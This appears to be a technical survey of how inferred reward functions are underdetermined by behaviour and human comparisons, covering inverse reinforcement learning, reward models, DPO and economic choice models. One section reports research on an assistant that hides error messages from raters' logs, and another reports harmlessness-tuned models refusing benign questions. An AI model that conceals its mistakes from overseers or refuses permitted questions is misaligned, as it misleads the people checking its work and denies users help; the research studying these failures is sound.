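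Assuming that only outcomes matter is sensible for a robot that has to deliver a parcel, but people often care about how things happen. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon wants to get there on foot, so an assistant that arranged a taxi to the finish line would not be helping.

A designer can respond by treating "at the finishing line, having run" and "at the finishing line, having taken a taxi" as different states. This works, but it can invalidate the guarantee. If the state records the person's whole history, each state has only one possible predecessor, so only states that share that predecessor can be linked. This breaks the chain of links, and the inferred reward can again include shaping. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the past matter to people before the method can infer anything about what they want.

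### What later tests of adversarial IRL found

The strongest evidence against AIRL comes from a maze task that Fu and colleagues had introduced, in which a wall moves between training and testing. They reported that only the state-only version reliably reached the goal after the move. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) repeated the task with a new policy trained from scratch on each reward:

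| Reward | Original maze | Maze with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons between paths | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | −27.3 | −22.7 |

The AIRL reward failed even in the original maze, although the policy AIRL had trained alongside it scored −5.43 there, almost as well as one trained on the true reward. According to the paper, the learned reward was reasonable on the paths this policy took and poor elsewhere, where a new policy starts out. Fu and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this problem and tried to reduce it by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds of training. Their theorem assumes a perfectly trained discriminator, so the failure doesn't refute it, but it does show how far practice can be from that assumption.

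In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the method and attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm. Some algorithms add an entropy bonus during training, and they argue that this bonus becomes mixed into the inferred reward and ties it to the original environment. They therefore learned the reward using an algorithm without the bonus, then trained in the new environment using one with it. Across five transfers in mazes and with altered simulated ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with the bonus transferred poorly. If they are right, two teams could both assume state-only rewards and still infer different values for the same person because they used different training algorithms.

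They also found a gap in the decomposability condition. Suppose a person in a middle place is equally likely to stay there or move to either of two places they can never leave, whatever they do. The middle place links all three, so the condition holds, but the person's actions can't reveal which of those two places they prefer. The earlier argument about links needs Φ to be equal at every possible next state, whereas with random outcomes only the averages have to agree.

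Zhang and his co-authors propose another condition, based on the rank of the table of transition probabilities, for discount factors close to 1. It excludes their example but not a similar one in which every action in every place leads to all three places with equal chance. There the rank condition holds, but the actions still reveal nothing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the exact requirement under the entropy model, that only a constant Φ can make Φ(state) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state) the same for every action. This requirement is harder to check than a chain of links because it depends on the actual probabilities.

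### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Everything so far has assumed a known behaviour model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much simplicity helps to infer preferences when that model is unknown. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy if its planner turns its reward function into that policy.

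Many very different pairs are compatible with a commuter who always takes A:

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses | What the assistant should take |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet and saved time, weights (1, 1) | Always picks the best route | F |
| Noise and delay, weights (−1, −1) | Always picks the worst route | E |
| To do exactly what they do | Always picks the best action | either |
| To avoid doing what they do | Always picks the worst action | either |
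| Nothing | Takes A whatever they want | either |

More mornings will not help, because every row predicts all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. They combine this with a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

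Scientists usually escape results like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes something out. Their proof that it doesn't help goes as follows:

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a small addition to the program makes it write out the policy.
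2. Another small addition turns the policy into any of the last three rows of the table. For the third row, it gives a reward of 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to all others.
3. These three pairs are therefore longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most the size of the additions. If the shortest takes a million bits and the additions 500, none of the three takes more than 1,000,500.
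4. Two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, turn any compatible pair into another. So whatever the true reward is, its exact opposite is almost as simple.

The proof holds for any programming language in which these additions are short.

### What the proof leaves to argument

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the others. Their proof doesn't show this, but they offer arguments for it. They point out that a sensible account of a person has to include the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account must include the size of this effect for each person and product. They add that judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, between people,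 and even within one person from day to day. Centuries of work on rationality have also not produced a simple way to separate wants from errors.

These arguments make it likely that the sensible pair is long. But the conjecture holds only if that pair is clearly longer than the shortest compatible pair, which might be long too. If people's brains contain something like separate wants and plans, the shortest program for their behaviour might include both, and the sensible pair would then be the simplest or close to it.

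The size of the additions also matters, because an explanation that is "nearly as simple" can still be much less probable. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes the sensible pair about 1,000 times as probable as a pair only 10 bits longer. Such a prior helps least against the opposite reward. A program that searches for the lowest number is as short as one that searches for the highest, so describing the commuter as someone who hates quiet and always chooses what they like least may take no extra bits.

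Reviews from NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised similar doubts about an earlier draft. One reviewer objected that it assumed, without justification, that the sensible explanation contains a lot of information beyond the policy, and asked for limits on the constants. After the authors replied, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the score, but still thought the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer considered the simplicity result the main contribution. Another reviewer complained that a paper about human irrationality had no human data.

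The same trick works in physics, where we could describe the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists everything that ever happens. This causes no trouble for a physicist who only wants to predict events, because the physicist can use the beginning and the law together. But an assistant has to separate the reward from the planner and act on the reward alone, so two planner-reward pairs that make identical predictions can lead to opposite actions.

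Looking inside the person may not help either. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. We know its whole program, but the program is the same whether flipping the switch represents coercive brain surgery, release from a tedious obligation, or a change in what the machine enjoys. In a note on the same post, Rohin Shah questions how widely the proof applies. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, and he thinks it suggests, but does not prove, that the simplicity penalties used in ordinary machine learning would fail too.

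### Limiting the planners

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about planners or rewards that can't be inferred from behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Some of the rules in this section supply some of these assumptions. If the reward may depend only on how quiet each route is and how much time it saves, nobody can want "to do exactly what they do", which rules out the third and fourth rows of the table. The second and fifth rows remain because they need an unusual planner rather than an unusual reward.

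Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, limited the possible planners by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who got the worst possible result in every task would also fit the assumption, so they tried two additions. In one, the program starts from a nearly perfect planner and adjusts it. In the other, it first learns the planner from tasks where the person's goals are already known.

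They simulated 12 kinds of people in grid worlds, including impatient, overconfident and short-sighted ones, and trained a neural network to act as the planner. The table shows how much of the possible reward an agent earned with the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12, and how well each method predicted the moves of the one perfectly rational person when the walls changed:

| Method | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted |
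|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's worry in practice. The method with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best, so a designer who judged the methods by their predictions would have picked it, even though it learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

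The third and fourth rows show that modest assumptions can recover most of the reward, at least for simulated people who are reasonably good at getting what they want. Replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced the share of the reward recovered. For the perfectly rational person, it fell from 98% with an exact planner to about 87% with the two learning methods. The method in the third row also needed the true reward in 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks. For a real commuter, somebody would have to supply those rewards, and they couldn't infer them from the commuter's behaviour alone.

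## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of language models usually try to learn what people want by asking them which of two responses to a prompt is better. They train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response, to agree with these judgements. Then they fine-tune the language model to write responses that score highly. Many reward functions fit the judgements equally well. Developers don't usually state a rule for choosing among them, but the network's design and training determine which one it learns.

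### Fitting rewards to comparisons

The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

probability of choosing y₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)])

The maximum entropy model gives the same formula for a choice between two routes. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences in reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that we can therefore add any number C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x, with a different number for each prompt, without changing the fit. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so their choices can't show whether an answer to a tax question is worth more than a poem. The comparisons also contain no direct information about responses unlike the ones raters saw,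 so the scores of those responses depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Why the constant for each prompt is usually harmless

Fine-tuning usually rewards high scores and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. It maximises

(average reward) − λ × (average of log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)])

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the fine-tuned one, and both averages are over responses from π. The best policy is

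π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding C(x) to every reward multiplies both the top and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/λ), which cancels. If the starting model is equally likely to give two responses, λ is 1 and the rewards are 2 and 1, the fine-tuned model gives the first response 73% of the time. With rewards of 102 and 101, it does exactly the same.

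Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this fact to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can put the first term into that formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the example, the first term is 0.38 for one response and −0.62 for the other, which differ by 1, just as the rewards of 2 and 1 do. DPO fixes a particular constant, but this choice doesn't affect the policy.

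The constant does matter when developers combine several reward models by taking the median or lowest score. If one model adds 100 to the score of every response to a prompt, the lowest score will always come from another model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

### What gradient descent selects

The scores of unfamiliar responses are a more serious problem because they can change which response ranks first. We can see what determines these scores in a reward model that has only the commuter's two weights and is trained on one comparison, in which A = (3, 1) beats B = (1, 2).

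Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choices. Comparisons are separable if some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly, and in that case gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, as they did for the commuter who takes A every morning.

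Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights nevertheless converges to the maximum-margin direction under the Euclidean limit. This holds for any starting weights, provided the model is linear, the weights are not penalized and the steps are small enough. Each comparison's contribution to the gradient is scaled by roughly exp(−margin). As the weights grow, the pairs with the narrowest margins therefore contribute almost all of the gradient, and these pairs determine the maximum-margin direction.

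For the commuter, that answer is (0.89, −0.45), so the assistant eventually takes the slow route E over the fast route F, even though nobody programmed a preference for a wide margin.

"Eventually" can be a long time, because the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(number of steps). With a learning rate of 1, the assistant's choice depends on the starting weights as follows:

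| Starting weights (w_q, w_t) | Steps before the assistant switches from F to E |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | about 80 |
| (1, 2) | about 4,400 |
| (1, 3) | about 240,000 |
| (1, 4) | about 13 million |

All four models rank A above B after the first step, so a developer can't use this comparison to decide when to stop training. If training ends after 1,000 steps, the commuter is sent on E under the first model and on F under the other three.

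Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, gradually removes the influence of the starting weights. But Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed amount of weight decay generally leads away from the maximum-margin answer. Suppose C = (2, 0), and the data contain two comparisons in which A beats B for every one in which A beats C. Without weight decay, the repetition makes no difference in the long run, and the weights approach the direction (0.89, 0.45), which favours F. With strong weight decay, all three comparisons affect the weights about equally, so the weights point roughly towards 2 × (2, −1) + (1, 1) = (5, −1), which favours E.

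The result also depends on the training algorithm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the widest margin for a fixed sum of absolute weights. Adam, a popular algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, leads to the widest margin for a fixed largest weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this result from linear models to some deep ones. The three limits on the commuter's weights, which earlier gave (0.89, −0.45), (1, 0) and (1, −1), therefore correspond to gradient descent, coordinate descent and Adam, respectively.

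### Limits of the theorem for deep networks

The 2017 theorem applies directly to a reward model if developers train only its last layer and leave the rest of the network fixed. Extensions to whole networks reach weaker conclusions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, but only once the training loss is very small. Gronich and Vardi assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the network is smooth and homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number.

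Both papers prove only that the weights approach a direction that satisfies the conditions for a locally maximal margin. A deep network can have many such directions, and they can give different scores to unfamiliar responses. All these results also require separable data, and the data stop being separable as soon as two raters disagree about the same pair. We therefore can't use the results to predict which responses a commercial reward model will score highest, but they give good reason to expect that changing the optimiser can change the scores.

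### Two ways to read a reward from the same network

The architecture can matter more than the optimiser. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs that use the same language model, comparisons and loss. An explicit reward model calculates the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the response. An implicit one uses the DPO formula, λ log(π/π₀).

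In a small test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to rank responses that agreed with a statement above ones that disagreed. Both kinds learned to rank the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, meaning they almost always ranked the disagreeing response higher.

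Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the data. In an explicit model, the reward rises if the response's representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. In an implicit model, the change also depends on the exact tokens (the words or parts of words that the model reads), so raising the reward of one sentence can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

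They then trained both designs on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each design ranked pairs correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
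| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit and implicit designs perform about equally well on held-out maths, but on the second maths dataset the implicit one is little better than chance. However, after training on chat, the implicit design did better on maths and code. Explicit models assume that people place similar value on responses with similar representations, while implicit models tie value more closely to wording.

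### Reward models that agree until someone optimises them

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that changing only the random seed used in training can produce different rewards. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, each with a different seed, which determined its starting weights and the sample of text it read. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed. They repeated this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

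On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when each reward model picked the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretrained copies disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue and at every size. Fine-tuning the language model to score highly on one reward model increased the disagreement, because its responses moved further from those that raters had compared.

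Averaging several reward models, or using a more cautious combination of their scores, reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models shared some mistakes. For example, language models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Agreement between reward models therefore doesn't show that the comparisons determined the answer, since the models may all have inherited the same tie-breaking rule.

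Even reward models that share nearly all their weights can disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads, each a single final layer, on one shared network with the same data. Their scores differed by more than the harmless constant C(x).

Later studies tested whether accuracy on comparisons predicts how useful a reward model will be. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a language model if the two had started from different base models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used a known reward to label the correct answers, and found that a reward model's accuracy on one set of prompts correlated negatively with how well the resulting language model performed on another set.

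*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that language models trained to score highly for harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what health benefits yogurt has. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate reward model penalised them. This problem didn't arise on a second dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusal was correct. Separately built reward models may also differ in their training data, so this case is weaker evidence about hidden tie-breaking than the experiment with random seeds.

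### Comparing parts of a task

Raters can also compare short clips of behaviour, such as two parts of a drive. The usual method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each clip's partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited comparisons of this kind can fail to identify the best policy.

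In one of their proofs, a safe action gives 0, and a risky action has even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. A rater who always prefers the higher reward ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, and would give the same ranking if the win were worth 9. But the risky action averages 0.5 with a win of 11 and −0.5 with a win of 9, so the best action changes from the risky one to the safe one. Noisy raters would reveal the difference in principle, but they would choose the safe result over the win only about once in 60,000 comparisons with a win of 11, and once in 8,100 with a win of 9.

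With or without noise, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, because both totals change by the same amount. Such a constant is harmless when a language model gives one response to each prompt. But it can change the best policy when an agent can decide how long a task lasts, as in the earlier maze example.

Developers of language models usually treat a whole response as one step. Knox and colleagues point out that the discount factor then has no effect on the comparisons. A developer who wants a model to plan over a long conversation must therefore choose how much weight to give later turns without evidence from the raters.

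Knox and colleagues' alternative assumes that raters judge how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues prove that, if raters follow the alternative model, unlimited comparisons identify the best policies. The model also predicted people's choices better in a simulated delivery task. However, it assumes that raters can recognise the best decision, which is less likely when the task requires expertise they don't have.

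### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also miss something that matters to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that raters read.

Here is a simplified version of their problem. Suppose the log shows whether the assistant installed the program, but not whether it turned off the error messages. When raters see that it installed the program, they think it equally likely that the messages were on or off:

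| What the assistant did | What raters see | True reward | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed it with messages on | Installed | 6 | −92 |
| Installed it with messages off | Installed | 2 | 100 |
| Skipped the installation | Not installed | 3 | 3 |

Both reward functions give "installed" an average of 4, so they predict the same choices no matter how many comparisons the raters make. But the second ranks the worst action first. This happens even if the designer knows exactly what the raters believe.

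Lang and colleagues prove the general result that comparisons leave the total reward free to change by a constant, plus any change that meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the raters' beliefs for everything they might see, and some reward function on states must be able to produce it. In one of their examples, only a change of zero meets both conditions, so the comparisons identify the total rewards up to a constant. In the example with hidden errors, a reward function can fit the comparisons and still assign an arbitrarily high value to a successful installation with hidden errors.

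If the designer wrongly assumes that raters see everything, fine-tuning favours behaviour that looks good to the raters. The assistant may hide its mistakes or waste effort on showing that it did well. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, other reward functions still fitted the comparisons, and the researchers attributed their success to luck.

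### Inferring what a language model was trained to want

Researchers also apply IRL to language models to recover the reward they were trained on. *Learning from Failures* tests this on models whose training reward is known. The researchers fine-tuned small language models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model, they then collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and inferred a reward that scores the later response higher.

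Their failure-aware method pays extra attention to pairs that the current reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It trains an added component on these pairs and demands a wider margin, or assumes less noise, than for the rest. It can also use toxicity labels to find its mistakes. The table compares the maximum entropy versions. The first column of results gives the chance of scoring a random preferred response above a random rejected one, and the second gives the distance from the true reward after removing differences in scale and constants:

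| Method | Correct ranking | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5% | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with labels | 90.9% | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 92.2% | 0.822 |

The version without labels ranked responses best but was furthest from the true reward. Its distance is the largest in the paper's table, although the text describes it as the smallest.

The inferred rewards were still useful for fine-tuning a model again. About 6% of the model's responses were toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with the standard one and 4% with the true reward.

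The paper also proves that requiring wider margins shrinks the feasible set, and presents this as reducing the ambiguity. But if the size of the rewards is not limited, any reward function that ranks every pair correctly can be scaled up to meet the stricter requirement. If it is limited, the method brings back the maximum-margin assumption that the preferred option wins clearly, and applies it most strongly to the pairs that may have been close.

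## When the choice of reward changes what an agent does

The rewards that researchers recovered from detoxified language models differed from the true reward but still worked for fine-tuning. Such differences cause more problems in other uses.

### The condition for a harmless choice

A tie-breaking rule is harmless for a use exactly when every reward function in the feasible set gives the same result in that use. Skalse and colleagues write this condition as a relation between two functions. Let f(R) be the evidence that a person with reward function R would produce, given unlimited data, and let g(R) be the result of the use. The choice is harmless if, for all pairs of reward functions,

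f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The function f sorts all reward functions into groups whose members the evidence cannot tell apart, and g sorts them into groups whose members lead to the same result. The choice of reward function is harmless if each of f's groups fits inside one of g's. For the commuter who always takes route A, f puts the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the same group, but if g picks the better of routes E and F, it puts those weights in different groups.

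Economists reached a matching result separately. They often impose a normalisation, a restriction that leaves a single answer, such as setting one payoff to zero. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) groups together all the settings of a model's unknowns that leave the whole model intact, including its assumptions. A true normalisation picks one member from each group. Gao proves that if a quantity varies within a group, the data cannot always determine it, whatever the normalisation. A single answer for such a quantity therefore comes from the normalisation rather than the data. Even a quantity that is constant within each group may remain undetermined, because the data may be ambiguous for other reasons.

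Gao uses temperature to illustrate the danger. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C becomes 1,000% warmer in Celsius, 53% warmer in Fahrenheit and 3.6% warmer in kelvin. The warming is the same on every scale, but the percentage depends on where each scale's zero is.

### Replanning where the person acted

The least demanding use of an inferred reward function is to compute a good policy for the environment in which the person was observed. Under the noisy behaviour models, any feasible reward function is sufficient for this. Skalse and colleagues prove that a feasible function can differ from the true one only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Neither difference affects which policies are best in that environment.

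Choosing a reward function is riskier if the observer assumes perfect optimisation, because the feasible set includes reward functions with ties. The weights (1, 2) make A and B worth 5 each, so they fit a commuter who always takes A. But an assistant that plans with them could take B, which would be worth 1 less than A each morning if the true weights are (1, 1). The zero reward makes all options equal, so an assistant that plans with it could do anything. The observer can be sure of a good policy only if the chosen reward function makes the person's policy strictly better than every other.

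Another approach is to assume that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action they never take must be worse. Skalse and colleagues show that all the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour under this assumption have the same optimal policies. This is a stronger assumption than perfect optimisation, because a commuter who is indifferent between two routes may still always take the same one out of habit.

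Knowing which policy is best isn't enough for an agent that fails to find it. Suppose the commuter always takes A, but a flaw in the assistant's training makes it consider only B and C. Knowing that A is best doesn't help it choose between them. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. The noisy models preserve this ranking within one environment, because potential shaping shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same amount.

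### Changing one thing at a time

Most uses change something. The earlier example of the person who leaves home for the office 90% of the time shows which changes matter. Under the maximum causal entropy model with γ = 0.9 and a noise level of 1, two reward functions fitted this behaviour: one with a reward of −0.11 for the trip and 0 at the office, the other with −9.11 and 10. Solving the model again after each of several changes gives the chance that the person sets out for the office:

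| Change | Office worth 0 | Office worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A bonus of 1 for setting out | 94% | 94% |
| All rewards doubled | 99% | 99% |
| Only the reward for setting out halved | 90% | 99% |
| Half of all trips end back at home | 90% | 20% |
| γ = 0.5 in place of 0.9 | 90% | 30% |

The pattern follows from a general result by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. Dynamic discrete choice is the economists' name for modelling people who pick from a list of actions while thinking ahead. Choose any action J as a reference and fix its reward in every state at whatever values you like. The person's behaviour then determines the rewards of every other action a:

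r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

Here r_a lists the rewards of action a in each state, F_a is the table of transition probabilities under that action, I is the identity matrix, and b_a depends only on behaviour and the transition probabilities. All the ambiguity is in r_J. Now suppose the new situation multiplies the rewards of each action by a matrix H_a, adds a known amount and turns M_a into M̃_a. The prediction is the same for every feasible reward function exactly when

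H_a M_a = M̃_a H_J

for every action a other than J.

The equation holds when a known bonus is added, because each H is still the identity and M is unchanged. It also holds when all rewards are multiplied by the same number, because that number appears on both sides. Multiplying only some of the rewards usually breaks it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three changes to the rewards are harmless for all transition probabilities: adding known amounts, multiplying everything by one number, and adding the same constant everywhere, even if that constant depends on the unknown rewards.

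If only the dynamics or the discount factor changes, the condition becomes M_a = M̃_a. It always holds when actions don't affect later states, because every M is then the identity, but it rarely holds otherwise.

### Why new dynamics cause trouble

Potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor. The 20% in the table is consistent with this because the reward function in the "office worth 10" column deducts its shaping term when the person sets out, rather than on arrival. That term offsets the value of being at the office and makes up 9 of the 9.11 points lost by going. A person whose trip fails therefore loses the 9 points and gets nothing back. If the reward function deducted them only on arrival, the person would still set out 90% of the time. As long as no trip ever failed, the person's behaviour could not show which version of the reward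 function was right.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on where a step ends, the inferred reward can have any average value in a new environment for every action whose outcome probabilities change. In the earlier bus example, the bus was on time half the days and boarding was worth 2 on average. Rewards of 4,902 for an on-time ride and −4,898 for a late one fit that average. If the bus starts arriving on time 51% of days, the same rewards make boarding worth 100 on average.

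Under the theorem, so small a change can have so large an effect only if the rewards are extreme. If no reward may exceed 10 in size, the new average must lie between 1.84 and 2.16. A limit on the rewards therefore gives some protection to a designer who moves an agent from a simulator to a slightly different real environment, provided the person's actual rewards stay within that limit. Better data about the old environment doesn't help, because even exact knowledge of the optimal value of every action there would leave the split between on-time and late rides undetermined. No demonstration that follows from those values can determine it either.

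Changing the discount factor can lead the agent to a worse policy even if the shaping term depends on the state the person actually reaches, because shaping terms cancel only under the original γ.

### Forbidden actions, bonuses and new options

Whether the choice of reward matters sometimes depends on the behaviour model. Suppose a commuter takes route A on 80% of mornings, B on 15% and C on 5%, and the city closes A. Under a Boltzmann model, B and C keep their ratio, so the commuter takes B 75% of the time. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove more generally that the choice of reward doesn't affect the predicted response to banning an action if everything else stays the same. If the ban also removes states, whether the choice matters can depend on where people go instead. But if the commuter is a perfect optimiser who always takes A, their choices don't show whether they prefer B or C, so we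 can't predict which they would take if A closed. We can only be certain that banning B or C would change nothing.

The same goes for a bonus. If the city pays riders of B a bonus worth 1, a noisy commuter who took A on 90% of mornings will take it on 77%. A perfect optimiser with weights (1, −1) prefers A by 3 and will keep taking it, while one with weights (1, 1.9) prefers A by only 0.1 and will switch. The noisy prediction also needs the bonus in the same units as the reward, so if the city pays in cash, somebody has to know how much cash a unit of reward is worth.

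Predicting behavior is harder when a new option is added. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, for the prediction not to depend on which reward was chosen, the new action's rewards must be a weighted combination of the old actions' rewards, with weights that add up to one, and its transition probabilities must match that combination. A route D halfway between A and B on both features qualifies. If the commuter takes A nine times out of ten when choosing between A and B, the model predicts 69% for A, 23% for D and 8% for B. Routes E and F don't qualify because they differ only in time saved, and the commuter's choices between A and B don't isolate the weight on time saved.

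### Measuring welfare

Judging a person's welfare requires knowing more about their reward function than predicting their behaviour does. In the office example, a bonus of 1 for setting out raises the value of being at home by 5.0 and the value of being at the office by 4.5, under both reward functions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, under the noisy models, a known addition to the reward always has the same effect on these values whichever of the equally good reward functions is used. But the two reward functions disagree about whether the person is better off at the office than at home, and no choice the person makes in this environment could settle it.

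Two reward functions can predict the same behaviour and still differ on whether a change is a gain or a loss. If all the rewards are doubled, both functions predict that the person will set out 99% of the time. But for someone currently at the office, one implies a loss of 0.9 and the other a gain of 9.1.

Gao examines which welfare measures depend on how reward is normalised in the simplest economic models of one-off choices. Choice probabilities are the same under every normalisation. The level of welfare varies with the normalisation, and so does a percentage change in welfare, because it is calculated by dividing by the level. In the standard logit model, where reward rises in proportion to money, the change in welfare measured in money does not depend on the normalisation. The unknown constant cancels in the difference, and doubling every reward also doubles the reward from each pound,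 so the amount in pounds stays the same. Gao warns that this cancellation may fail in richer models, for example if people differ in their tastes.

For a perfect optimiser, we can only bound the effect of even a known bonus. A bonus of 1 on route B is worth nothing to a commuter who prefers A by 3, but it is worth 0.9 to one who prefers A by 0.1.

The table collects the verdicts. The middle column assumes that the observer knows the noise level, the person's discount factor and how the environment works:

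| Use | Same result for every feasible reward, noisy choices? | Same result, perfect optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a best policy in the same environment | Yes | Only among rewards that make the person's policy strictly best |
| Adding a known bonus | Yes | Not in general |
| Multiplying all rewards by one positive number | Yes | Yes, apart from ties |
| Multiplying only some rewards | Rarely | Not in general |
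| Forbidding an action, with the rest unchanged | Yes | Only if the person never takes it |
| New dynamics | Rarely | Rarely |
| New discount factor | Rarely | Rarely |
| Welfare effect of a known bonus | Yes | No, but it has limits |
| Level of welfare | No | No |

These conclusions also assume one person acting alone. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey by Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), reports that when several players interact, even the predicted response to a known bonus can depend on the choice of reward. If the city pays one commuter to take B, the bus gets more crowded for the others. The first commuter's new habits in effect change the dynamics for them, and their response depends on rewards that nobody can infer.

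### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how large the errors can be in a simulated market where they know the truth. Each period, a firm decides whether to be active. Demand changes at random. An active firm that was already in the market pays a fixed cost and earns operating profits of 13.5 when demand is high, 6 when it is medium and 0.17 when it is low. A firm that enters pays an entry cost and starts earning in the next period. A firm that leaves receives the scrap value of its equipment. The discount factor is 0.95.

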